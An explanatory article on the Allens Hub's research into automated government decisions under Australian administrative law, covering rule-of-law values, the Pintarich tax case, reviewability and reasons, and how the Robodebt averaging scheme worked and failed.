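# Allens Hub research on automated government decisions and administrative law

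## The Allens Hub, automated decisions and the rule of law

The Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation was a community of scholars at UNSW Sydney who studied how law and technological change affect each other. Part of their work dealt with automated decision-making (ADM), the use of a computer system to make, or help make, an official decision, such as whether a person gets a welfare payment. According to the Hub's last *Annual Report*, for 2023–24, it ran from 1 November 2017 to 1 June 2024 as a partnership between the university's law faculty and Allens, an international law firm. Allens sponsored it in two rounds of three years, and the Law Society of New South Wales paid for a separate stream on the legal profession. Allens gave advice and direction mainly through the steering committee that governed the Hub. The Hub counted 93 policy submissions to governments, parliamentary committees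 and law reform bodies. Such submissions give their authors' views. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 response to a proposed federal ethics framework, Zalnieriute and Gould-Fensom write that the opinions are their own and not positions of the Hub or of UNSW Law.

Lyria Bennett Moses, a UNSW law professor, directed the Allens Hub. Monika Zalnieriute was its research fellow until August 2020 and later led its stream on AI decision-making and law; a research repository now lists her under Vilnius University. George Williams, who was dean of UNSW Law at the launch according to the Law Society of NSW's *New innovation*, sat on the advisory board until 2020. Janina Boughey's link to the Hub is looser. She is not on the Hub's own list of everyone who had been a member, and her UNSW staff page, *Associate Professor Janina Boughey*, describes her as director of two projects at a different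 UNSW body, the Gilbert + Tobin Centre of Public Law. But that centre was the Hub's partner in a stream called Technologies and the Rule of Law, according to the Hub's *Annual Report* for 2020, and Boughey has written several times with Hub members, so her work belongs with theirs.

### How administrative law controls officials

Administrative law governs how government bodies use their powers and how people can challenge them. In Australia, it starts from the premise that an official has no power over anyone unless a law, nearly always a statute, confers it. Suppose a statute provides that a department head "may" waive a debt if the debtor is in hardship. Only the department head, or someone properly acting for that person, can waive the debt, and only if it is the kind of debt the statute covers.

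The word "may" gives the official a choice, which lawyers call a discretion, and the official must actually make that choice in each case. The department can write a policy to guide its staff, for instance that they should normally refuse anyone with savings above $5,000. But an official who treats the policy as an unbreakable rule has "fettered" the discretion, and the refusal is unlawful. Officials must usually also give the person a fair hearing, which means telling them what counts against them, listening to their answer, and deciding without bias.

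A program that refuses every debtor with savings above $5,000 does what the rule against fettering forbids. The Administrative Review Council, then the federal government's advisory body on administrative law, concluded in 2004 that computers could help an official exercise a discretion but should not exercise it in the official's place.

A person who objects to a decision can go to a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman. In judicial review, a court checks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. The main federal statute for this is the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, or ADJR Act. The High Court also has a power under the Constitution to review the actions of federal officers, and Parliament cannot take that power away. A person who wins usually gets a fresh decision from the department, which may lawfully go against them again. In merits review,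 a tribunal considers afresh what the right decision is and can replace the original. The federal tribunal for this has been the Administrative Review Tribunal since October 2024. An ombudsman investigates poor administration and makes recommendations but cannot overturn decisions.

Courts and tribunals act only when somebody brings a case. That works well enough when one official has made one mistake about one person. But a mistake in a program affects everyone whose file it processes, and each of them sees only their own letter, which looks plausible.

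Justice Melissa Perry, a Federal Court judge who also sat on the Hub's advisory board, argues in the Federal Court of Australia's *iDecide* that officials using computers must meet the same public law values as any other decision-maker: legality, procedural fairness, reasons, and effective access to merits and judicial review. Perry concedes that the technology has changed a great deal since 2004, but thinks these values still apply and that no new set of principles is needed.

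### Two kinds of automation

The Hub's researchers started from the rule of law, the ideal that law governs a society and binds its officials along with everyone else. This standard is broader than the grounds on which a person can sue. *The Rule of Law and Automation of Government Decision-Making* (Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams, 2019), an article in the *Modern Law Review*, examines how automation affects the rule of law and begins by dividing automation into two types.

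With pre-programmed rules, people write the rules and the computer applies them to the facts of a case. Programmers have long called the more elaborate versions expert systems. A program that calculates each student's allowance from stored rates and income limits uses pre-programmed rules.

A predictive inference system derives its rules from past data, as machine learning does. In the common "supervised" form, developers feed the software many old cases with known outcomes, such as whether a person reoffended within two years. The software finds the combinations of traits that tended to go with each outcome, then scores new people by how closely they match. The authors' American example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that many United States courts have used to advise judges on sentencing and probation.

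Whether a rule is pre-programmed or learned affects what a lawyer can check. Anyone with access to the code can check a pre-programmed rule against the statute, but a learned rule has no statutory counterpart. No legislature decided that people who moved house twice in a year deserve closer supervision; the rule's only basis is that the software found such people resembled earlier offenders.

Many real systems mix the two categories. A tax office might use a learned score to select returns and a fixed rule to send a letter to everyone who scores above 70. A 2019 Commonwealth Ombudsman guide avoids this difficulty by defining an automated system broadly, as one that automates "part or all" of an administrative decision-making process. In a mixed system, the categories describe individual components, and a reviewer has to ask where each component's rule came from.

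### Four values, and what automation does to them

Scholars have long argued about what the rule of law means, so using it as the standard needs some defence. In *Automating government decision-making*, a book chapter that reworks the argument, Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams (2021) defend the choice on the practical ground that people worldwide accept the rule of law as guidance on how governments should behave. They admit that the concept is elusive and decline to add another full theory of it. Their working version, which Zalnieriute and Gould-Fensom call "minimalist" in restating the 2019 article, consists of transparency, accountability, predictability and consistency, and equality before the law. These values mostly concern how a government applies its rules, rather than whether the rules are just.

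The two kinds of automation differ most in transparency. A published program is in principle more open than a clerk's reasoning, because a welfare adviser can run it on a client's figures and see the result. Zalnieriute and Gould-Fensom draw on the scholar Jenna Burrell to describe three ways openness can fail. First, the owner may keep the method secret. Northpointe (now called Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, has treated its methods as commercial secrets. Second, the method may be public, but most people lack the training to read it. Third, even trained people may be unable to follow how the program and the data interact, because the software does not reason in steps that a human would recognise. Disclosure removes the secrecy but does little about the other two problems. The Hub authors still favour open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, for decisions with effects as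 serious as the loss of liberty.

Accountability means that somebody answers for a decision and can put it right. Computers can help, since a well-designed system logs what information it used and which version of the rules it applied, and an auditor can reconstruct the result years later. They can also scatter responsibility. The agency sets the policy, a contractor writes the code and an official signs the letter, and each can point to the others. COMPAS serves as the authors' example here too. The sentencing judge answers for the sentence, yet neither the judge nor the defendant can examine how the company turned answers and records into a score. (Whether a person can demand reasons for such a decision is a legal question of its own.)

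The case for automation is strongest on predictability and consistency. Welfare and tax statutes are long and constantly amended, so even conscientious officials sometimes apply outdated rules. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, two American scholars whom Zalnieriute and Gould-Fensom cite, are among those who expect algorithms to bring government action closer to the law for this reason. A pre-programmed system does not get tired or disregard inconvenient rules, but it applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one. Zalnieriute and Gould-Fensom give the Australian example of Robodebt, a scheme that raised welfare debts by averaging people's income across fortnights and that proved unlawful. They observe that human officials also make errors, but that Robodebt stood out for the number it made.

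Predictive systems have a further weakness here because developers retrain them. The same person with the same history may get a different score in March than in January, even though Parliament has not changed the law. Citizens cannot plan around a correlation as they can around a published income limit.

Equality before the law requires officials to apply the law to everyone alike, whatever their status. A computer that is not given an applicant's accent or surname removes some common sources of prejudice, but past data can reintroduce it. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol the first district heavily and catch 50 offenders, but catch only 20 in the second. A system that learns from the arrest records will calculate offending rates of 5 per cent and 2 per cent, and will rate people from the first district as two and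 a half times as risky, although people in both districts offend at the same rate. If it sends more police to the first district, next year's records will seem to confirm its ratings. Zalnieriute and Gould-Fensom again cite COMPAS, both because of the concern about racial bias and because secrecy makes such bias hard for a defendant to prove.

China's Social Credit System shows a drawback of keeping the list of values so short. Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams discuss the system in a follow-up article, *The Rule of Law "By Design"?*, which examines whether engineers could build the rule of law into technology so that it more or less enforced itself. The system promises perfectly predictable, consistent and equal enforcement. If that promise is accepted, an intrusive system of surveillance does well on two of the four values. It would still have to meet the demanding requirements of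 transparency and accountability, but a minimalist account provides no grounds for condemning the surveillance itself.

### A published formula and a secret score

Two cases near opposite ends of the range illustrate how the four values apply. The first is a hypothetical student allowance of $600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar the student earns above $200. The statute sets out the formula and a computer applies it. A student who earns $320 is $120 over the limit, so she loses $60 and receives $540. She can work this out on paper. If the department pays her $500, she can show a tribunal that it underpaid her by $40. Every other student who earns $320 also gets $540. The computer does at least as well as human clerks on all four values, and it is faster.

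Even so, the good result depends on conditions outside the formula. The programmers must have read the statute correctly, the earnings figure must be accurate for that fortnight, and someone must have the authority to fix mistakes. Many benefit statutes also contain a clause for special circumstances, which no formula captures. People tend to underestimate how complicated a system that looks simple can be. FEPS (2025), a European policy foundation, published a Gothenburg researcher's account of how a seemingly straightforward algorithm for placing Swedish children in schools had serious consequences for thousands of them.

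A commercial tool might rate a defendant awaiting sentence 8 out of 10 for risk of reoffending. He can check whether the tool has his age and record right, but he cannot find out how much each fact counted, or whether he would have scored 5 had he lived somewhere else. Eric Loomis was in roughly this position when he challenged the use of COMPAS in his case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges go on consulting the score, so long as it did not determine the sentence. That limit keeps a human formally in charge, but it gives the defendant no way to show that the score is wrong, and a judge who has seen the score cannot easily disregard it.

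The score may be perfectly consistent in that identical inputs give identical outputs. But this kind of consistency is worth much less, because the defendant can compare the tool's output only with itself, while the student can compare her payment with a rule that Parliament made.

Comparing these cases can mislead because they differ in two respects at once. The formula is human-written and public, while the score is learned and secret. But a government could learn a short table of points from past data and publish it in full, so that any defendant could add up the score by hand. A department could also write fixed rules and refuse to release them. Much of what is wrong with the secret score comes from the contract between a court system and a supplier, and a better contract would fix it. Even after full disclosure, the score would still depend on past data and any unfairness in them, and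 no one could follow the reasoning of the more complex models.

Zalnieriute and colleagues conclude that automation can both enhance and detract from rule of law values. Given their analysis, they could hardly have concluded otherwise, because a program never departs from its rule, which improves consistency when the rule is lawful and multiplies the damage when it is not. A single answer for "automation" would have to average over cases as different as the student's allowance and the defendant's score.

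### What later writers have made of it

A Chinese version of the article appeared in the journal *Theory Monthly* in 2020. Huggins (2021), writing in the *UNSW Law Journal* on automation and judicial review, cites the article for the distinction between rules-based and machine-learning systems. Huggins then considers what courts can do about each kind and finds that existing law fits poorly in places. The rule against bias, for example, developed around officials with a closed mind or something to gain, and does not easily cover a skew hidden in data.

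The list of values has had fewer followers. Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, keeps transparency and accountability but adds rationality, participation and efficiency, which Ng presents as values of administrative law. Adding participation fills a gap, because an Australian official must normally hear a person before deciding against them, and none of the four minimalist values quite covers that duty. A department could publish its rule, apply it equally to everybody and answer for the result without asking the people concerned for their side. European lawyers often work from a list of six principles that includes legality, judicial review and the separation of powers. These principles raise the question of who gets to make the rules, which is peripheral to the shorter list.

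Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that, contrary to the usual worries, automated systems that avoid the need for human discretion realise the rule of law more completely than human administration can. They draw on theories that define freedom and equality by the absence of domination and hierarchy. On this view, an applicant who depends on an official's judgment is under that official's power, even if the official uses it kindly. Removing the need for discretion removes that relationship.

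*AI, the Rule of Law and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, an essay on a constitutional law blog, in effect replies that automating government moves discretion to the few people who design the system rather than removing it. Civil servants have professional duties to the public interest and exercise judgment after seeing the particular case, whereas coders exercise it in advance, centrally, for everybody. The essay calls the result a "rule of coders" and warns that automation can oversimplify a law that was left open so officials could balance competing aims.

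Both sides are partly right, and the published formula shows where each might be. Where Parliament has fixed the amount of an allowance, an official's "judgment" can only be error or favouritism, and Sparks and Jayaram are right to want it gone. Where Parliament has written that an official "may" waive a debt, it chose to have a person consider the debtor's situation. In Australian law, a department that replaces that consideration with code fetters the official's discretion rather than freeing the debtor from arbitrary power.

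The 2019 framework also predates AI tools now available to many officials. Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, said in an August 2025 speech that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had made it far easier for civil servants without technical training to use AI in their work. These models count as predictive inference because they derive their behaviour from past text. But agencies build or buy systems such as COMPAS and the student allowance program for a particular kind of decision, and a reviewer can at least locate them. An official who pastes a debtor's letter into a chatbot and adopts its summary has also automated part of a decision, and the department may have no record of it.

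## When a machine's output is a decision, and who must explain it

A person who wants a court to review a decision has to show that somebody made one. This is easy when an official considers an application and signs a letter, but harder when a computer produces the letter, as in the Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

### The tax office letter

Joseph Pintarich lodged several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) sent him an account for $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. The Commissioner of Taxation has discretion to remit, or cancel, such interest, and Pintarich's accountant asked for a full remission. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who had authority to grant it but wrongly believed he could not remit more than $75,000.

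The two men spoke by phone in early December. According to Celantano's note of the call, he wanted the tax paid in full while the ATO considered the interest. Pintarich remembered him saying that payment by February would end the matter, and asked him to put that in writing for the bank.

Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated and sent a letter without his reading it. In the letter the ATO agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it described as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. Pintarich's bank relied on the letter when it lent him money, and he paid on the due date. The ATO then told him that he still owed the interest, which had reached $361,222.47 by August 2015. In 2016 it remitted a small part of the interest.

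Pintarich argued that the ATO had already remitted the interest by sending the letter, and had no power to decide the question again. All three judges agreed that the letter's natural meaning was that the payment would clear the whole account. But he lost two to one and had to pay the ATO's costs. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to remit this interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. Celantano had reached a conclusion about when Pintarich could pay but not about the interest, so the ATO had made no decision to remit it, despite the letter.

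Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his ordinary job and had authority to do it. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. That official has made a decision, even if it is not the one he intended. Kerr also thought that the majority's description of decision-making was fast becoming "an artefact of the past", because agencies already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk.

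The majority conceded that people might see the result as unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often. Kerr was sceptical, and that scepticism looks well founded now that officials can have a chatbot draft their letters. The ATO could also have made a more conventional argument, but it chose not to. It could have said that Celantano made a decision by mistake and that the mistake deprived the decision of legal effect, which sometimes allows an agency to decide again. An agency can therefore sometimes correct a bad letter without a rule that decisions require a mental process.

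### From one letter to full automation

Ng (2021), in *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State*, draws a much wider consequence from the majority's test. The argument runs as follows:

1. A court can review something under the ADJR Act only if it is a "decision", of an administrative character, made under an enactment.
2. A decision requires a mental process of deliberation.
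3. When a system runs without human involvement, there is no such process.
4. So a fully automated outcome is unlikely to be reviewable under the Act.

Ng warns that this could give agencies a perverse incentive to automate fully, since they would avoid judicial review by doing so.

The Act generally requires a decision, but it defines making one broadly, to include "doing or refusing to do any other act or thing". The High Court has narrowed this to outcomes that are generally final or operative. An automated refusal of a pension easily meets that description. The Act also lets people complain that an official has failed to make a decision the law required. An agency that denied its computer's refusal was a decision would therefore be admitting that it had never dealt with the application.

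The claim that every decision requires a mental process is the weakest part of the argument. The majority in *Pintarich* were interpreting only the power to remit tax interest, in a dispute about whether the ATO had already used it. They took their test from a refugee case about when a tribunal member's signed decision became final, where nobody doubted that the member had thought about the decision. They accepted that the test might not suit every issue. They also said that cases on what is reviewable under the ADJR Act were of little or no help to them, so it is odd to use their test to interpret that Act.

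They also had to distinguish a Western Australian case. Two organisers had each applied to hold a beach polo tournament on the same beach on the same day, and the local council granted one application. The court held that in doing so the council had decided to refuse the other, even without considering a refusal. So, at least under some review statutes, a decision can exist without a separate mental process.

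Still, Huggins shares Ng's worry, and in *Addressing Disconnection* also reads the case as endorsing a narrow idea of a decision, which fits automation badly. A government lawyer could cite the case to resist review.

A program has no mind, but an official who approves a rule refusing everyone with an income above $1,100 has, in a sense, reached a conclusion about all of them. A court could treat that as the mental process. To do so, it would have to go further than the majority, who looked for a conclusion on Pintarich's own application. The idea works poorly for a rule that software has learned from past data, because the official who approved the software may not know the rule.

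Adding a person to the process does not settle the matter either, since there was a person at the keyboard in Pintarich's case. Ng thinks a human who decides with a computer's help still makes a decision under the majority's test. But Huggins points out that people tend to trust automated results and lack the time to question them, so they may only rubber-stamp what the system produces.

If the ADJR Act did not apply, other routes to court might be open. The High Court's power under section 75(v) of the Constitution covers officers of the Commonwealth, but courts have understood an officer to be a formally appointed natural person, which excludes a computer. Ng suggests that review might still be possible, though perhaps not of the automated decision itself, and found no definitive case law as of 2021. The Federal Court has a similar power under section 39B of the Judiciary Act, which also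 covers disputes arising under federal statutes generally. Huggins notes that narrow readings of "decision" had pushed litigants towards that section before automation became an issue. A Robodebt case reached the Federal Court in 2019, but the government consented to the orders, so the case did not test whether automation limits the court's power.

The danger, then, is more that people lose the simplest way of challenging automated decisions in court than that courts can't review them at all. To fix this, Ng proposes amending the ADJR Act's definition of a decision to include decisions that an automated system makes wholly or partly.

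### What deeming provisions settle

Parliament has often dealt with the problem in advance through deeming provisions, which treat a computer's output as the decision of a named minister or official. Under social security law, for example, the head of the department can arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then legally count as the department head's own. Huggins lists more than twenty federal statutes that authorise computers to make decisions for officials, in fields including citizenship, child support and carbon credits.

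Where such a clause applies, the argument from mental processes is much weaker, because Parliament has said that there is a decision, and a court can order a human official to decide again.

But a court that knows who made a decision still has to determine whether it was lawful. Suppose a statute requires the department head to consider hardship before refusing to waive a debt, and a program refuses without any information about hardship. The clause makes this the department head's refusal, so a court could set it aside like any other refusal by an official who ignored hardship. The department might reply that Parliament, by letting a computer decide, accepted whatever consideration a computer can give. Australian courts have required an "active intellectual process" from officials who must consider something, and Huggins lists as an open question whether relying on an automated system falls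 short of it.

A clause about decisions that computers make may also miss cases like Pintarich's, in which an official uses a computer only to write the letter. And it makes requests for reasons awkward to answer, because the legally responsible official may never have seen the file.

### Tribunals and outsourced systems

Merits review raises a different difficulty, because a tribunal has to reach the "correct or preferable" decision. Janina Boughey discusses this in *The Automated State* (2021), which Boughey edited with Katie Miller. The publisher, Federation Press, lists Boughey's own chapter as "Outsourcing Automation: Locking the 'Black Box' inside a Safe". As Ng reports the argument, Boughey thinks that a tribunal member who cannot understand an automated system's decision might not be satisfied that it meets this standard.

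An agency's inability to explain an automated decision could work in the applicant's favour on merits review. In judicial review, the applicant usually has to prove a legal error, so the applicant suffers if nobody can work out what the system did. A tribunal on merits review starts again, so if the dispute is about income, the member can read the payslips and apply the statute without knowing why the computer refused the claim. If the agency's only evidence is a score that it cannot explain, the member has good reason to give the score little weight.

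Boughey's point is more troubling where the law requires a prediction, such as whether someone is likely to breach visa conditions, because the tribunal member may have no better evidence than the score. Ng adds that in 2021 it was still unsettled whether the federal tribunal could review automated decisions at all.

The safe in Boughey's title refers to outsourcing. A system that is hard to understand becomes even harder to examine when a contractor owns it. Ng describes this effect under freedom of information law, drawing on Darren O'Donovan's chapter in the same book. The law exempts trade secrets and commercially valuable information from release, which covers much of the material about an AI system. The exemption gives governments an incentive to buy systems instead of building them.

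Even building a system in-house does not guarantee access. In *Cordover and Australian Electoral Commission* (2015), a tribunal held that source code the commission had developed itself was a trade secret. The commission had limited the code's circulation, and disclosure might reduce its commercial value. Ng concludes that a private supplier's code is very likely to be exempt as well.

### A right to reasons

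Australian officials have no general common law duty to explain their decisions. Any such duty comes from statute, above all section 13 of the ADJR Act. Under that section, a person who could seek review of a decision can usually ask for a written statement of the factual findings, the evidence for them and the reasons. If an automated refusal is not a decision, the person it affects loses this right as well.

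In 2020, Lyria Bennett Moses and Edward Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, published the article *Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence: A Right to Reasons*. Huggins cites it among the works that find automation in tension with administrative law, and again on whether explaining how an algorithm works can satisfy a duty to give reasons. The basic case for a right to reasons is the same whether a person or a computer made the decision. Without reasons, an applicant cannot tell whether an appeal is worthwhile, and a court has little to examine. An agency that knows it must explain its decisions also has an incentive not to buy a system it cannot explain.

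An explanation of an automated decision can be a legal justification, which connects the facts of a case to the criteria in the statute, or a technical account, which describes how a model turned its inputs into a result.

Suppose a statute gives a carer's supplement to anyone who provides at least 20 hours of care a week and earned less than $1,100 in the fortnight before claiming. Ana claims it, and the department refuses. In its letter, the department accepts that she provides 26 hours of care a week but finds that her employer paid her $1,240 in that fortnight. That sum includes $310 in back pay for work she did a month earlier, which the department counted as earned on the day she received it.

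Ana now knows that the whole dispute is about $310. If the law counts income when a person earns it, her figure is $930 and she qualifies. She can make that argument, and a tribunal can decide it, without knowing anything about computers.

Suppose the department writes instead that an eligibility model, trained on 400,000 past claims, gave Ana a score of 0.38 when she needed 0.50. The department adds that the model is 94 per cent accurate and that her postcode and number of recent employers lowered her score most. Even if all of this is true, she cannot tell whether the department thinks she earned too much or provided too little care. The accuracy figure measures how the model performed on other people's claims, so it doesn't show whether the model was right about hers.

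The technical account is still useful because it shows that Ana's postcode counted against her, although the statute makes postcode irrelevant, and a lawyer could build a challenge on that. A right limited to legal justifications might miss the problem. The department could let the model refuse Ana and then have somebody write a sensible letter about back pay, even if back pay had nothing to do with the refusal. Huggins cites the scholar Will Bateman's point that reasons must come from the person who exercised the power, not from a lawyer or public relations expert. This makes it doubtful that an automated system can supply legally adequate reasons. Explaining a decision is easiest where people wrote the rules, because a log of the rules that the program applied can serve as both the technical and the legal explanation. With a learned model, an agency may need to give both and show that they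 match.

People also need to know that a decision was automated before they can ask how it was made. In a 2023 Federal Court of Australia speech, *The Future of Administrative Discretions*, Justice Perry said there was no effective way to track governments' use of automation. A bill now before the federal parliament would require agencies to explain automated decisions to the people affected, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

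Since February 2026, people in the United Kingdom have had a right to information about significant decisions based on their personal data and made solely by automated processing. They can also make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. A British agency can therefore avoid these particular safeguards by meaningfully involving a human, whereas on Ng's reading of Australian law, an agency might escape review by removing the human.

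### Can existing law absorb automation?

Cary Coglianese, the American scholar who expects algorithms to bring government closer to the law, thinks existing administrative law can mostly handle automated decisions. American courts have never required exhaustive reasons. An inspector who fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain exactly how it works. Similarly, an agency could describe what an algorithm is for and what data it uses, then show by testing that it works at least as well as the previous process. American courts also tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. But Coglianese thinks agencies would still have to justify their design choices and deal with bias, and people would still need a human to hear them out.

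The thermometer is a good analogy for some systems because it measures what the food rule is about. Ana's score estimates how officials would have treated her, based on how they treated people like her, rather than measuring her income or hours of care. If those officials misread the statute, a model can match their decisions almost perfectly and still be wrong. Testing is much more convincing where the legal question is factual and somebody can later find out the answer.

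Huggins argues that doctrine and regulation both have to change, partly for reasons specific to Australia. Australian courts do not defer to officials' interpretation of ambiguous statutes, so an agency that has tested its software thoroughly can still lose in court because it misunderstood the Act. The agency also cannot ask a court beforehand whether the code is right, because the Constitution prevents federal courts from giving advice without a live dispute. Courts therefore cannot catch a program's mistake before it spreads, which is why Huggins wants regulation as well as new doctrine. Huggins accepts that well-designed systems using appropriate data may fit the existing rules, and that judges should not change the law so freely that it becomes unpredictable.

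Coglianese may well be right about what reasons an American court would accept. But Australian agencies cannot count on the same deference, and Huggins's point about timing would hold even if they could, since adequately explaining one decision does not stop the next thousand. Bello y Villarino (2023), in a book that Zalnieriute co-edited, gives another reason for caution. Legal systems have coped relatively well with government computers so far, without the upheaval that Robert McBride predicted in 1967. Their past success would be a poor guide if AI finally brings that upheaval, as it may.

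Generative AI, which produces text and other material on request, also adds pressure from outside government. In *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Boughey (2026) credits the technology with many changes that seem overwhelmingly positive, such as captioned meetings and apparently more accurate medical diagnosis, but also observes that large language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. People go to these bodies to test the reasons they have been given, and a busier tribunal has less time for each case. Boughey also mentions a worry about "cognitive surrender", in which students who hand their work to a chatbot fail to learn to research and think critically.

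Officials could fall into the same habit. A chatbot can write fluent reasons for a refusal in seconds, even if nobody has thought about the claim. If an official sends them out unread, the applicant gets a letter that looks much better reasoned than Pintarich's. Under the majority's test, whether a decision had been made would still depend on what the official was thinking, which the applicant cannot tell from the letter.

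## How Robodebt worked and what the Hub's submission said about it

Robodebt used much simpler technology than a chatbot. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare office Centrelink, used automation to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The department billed hundreds of thousands of people, often for money they did not owe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023.

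### From tax data to a debt

The Commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The department obtained from the tax office the income that employers had reported for each person, often as one total for the financial year.
2. A computer compared this with the earnings the person had declared to Centrelink.
3. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the person, who had to go online and explain why.
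4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period.
5. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the system counted an overpayment, and the department raised a debt.
6. The department took the money out of current benefits, or demanded repayment from people who had left the system. It could also send in debt collectors and seize tax refunds.

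Here is an example with invented figures. Leah earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives a $600 benefit for the other 13. She declares everything correctly and owes nothing. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year without saying when she left. The system divides this by 26 and gets $1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150, an income of $1,000 cuts it by $425, to $175. So the system calculates that Centrelink overpaid Leah by $425 in each of 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for $5,525. The department also added a 10 per cent penalty to such debts, which would bring hers to $6,077.50.

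If Leah logged on and truthfully confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year, the system would treat her answer as agreement and average the total, which could trigger this debt. The Commission found that people in this position got no warning of what would follow.

Averaging works for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), the department's own 2014 analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount. Officials therefore knew the method was unreliable before the scheme began, although the figure does not mean that 95 per cent of people owed nothing.

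The department had matched tax data for years, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply payroll details. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches, which would have taken more than 40 years to review at the old rate.

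Recipients now had to do the investigating, sometimes for jobs they had held five years earlier. Centrelink's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. In pilots in 2015, about 60 per cent of people did not respond, and many later letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

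### The legal flaw and the cost

The Social Security Act 1991 bases a person's benefit on their actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. A yearly average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight unless other evidence shows that their pay was steady. Averaging was sometimes lawful. The Act allowed a form of it in narrow circumstances, and officials occasionally used it before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, averaging became automatic when recipients did not prove that their income was different, although the government had the burden of proving that a debt existed.

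Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, raised the problem in 2014. A brief to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. The Commission classed both as serious corrupt conduct but cleared four other people of corruption. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

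Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sued the government in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as nil, hoping to end her case without a ruling. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. The government settled Amato's case in November, and the court declared that such data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. That same month, the government stopped relying solely on averaging, and it closed the scheme on 30 June 2020. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a further $1.751 billion in debts.

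The refunds were separate from compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, group members received about $112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another $475 million on 23 June 2026, bringing compensation to about $587 million. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants have registered for the $475 million, an average of $3,800 each, though individual payments will vary. The larger figure of $548.5 million in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) includes legal and administrative costs.

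The government had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion. In 2023 the Commission estimated that the scheme had saved about $406 million and cost about $971 million, a net loss of $565 million even before the latest settlement.

### The submission's five criteria

In February 2023, while the Commission was still holding hearings, it received a joint submission by Tim de Sousa of the Australasian Society for Computers and Law, the public sector reformer Pia Andrews, and Lyria Bennett Moses. The Australasian Society for Computers and Law and UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission* (2022) has the wrong year on its first page, since the Commission did not exist until August 2022. It argues that Robodebt showed the effects of "poorly designed and implemented automation" rather than the dangers of automation. It proposes that automated government decisions should be transparent, traceable, accountable,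 appealable and beneficial. These criteria come from the Rules as Code movement, which writes legal rules in a form that computers can run, and an appendix applies them to Robodebt.

A transparent system is one whose rules the public can read and test, ideally as open-source code. The Hub's submission argues that publishing the rules would have let independent assessors prove from the start that averaging was flawed. It would have, since the proof takes only a few lines of arithmetic. But the department already had its own 2014 analysis. By January 2017, journalists and welfare groups had also explained the problem publicly, yet the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

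The Ombudsman, an independent assessor, also missed the flaw in the rules. He examined them in early 2017 and concluded that they accurately captured the legislation. Officials had first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him and then given a false explanation of why it no longer applied. Publication might have done more good in 2015, when Cabinet approved a plan that did not mention averaging, because a program is harder to stop once its savings are in the budget.

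To make a decision traceable, an agency has to show which rules it applied, to what facts, and on what evidence. The Robodebt notices did not explain the calculation. The submission includes a sketch of a better letter, in which the department states how it averaged the person's income and what it assumed. Leah would have read that the department assumed she earned $1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed, and she would have known what to correct. Such a letter would have helped many people, but not those who never received it or those whose employers had gone out of business and could not supply payslips.

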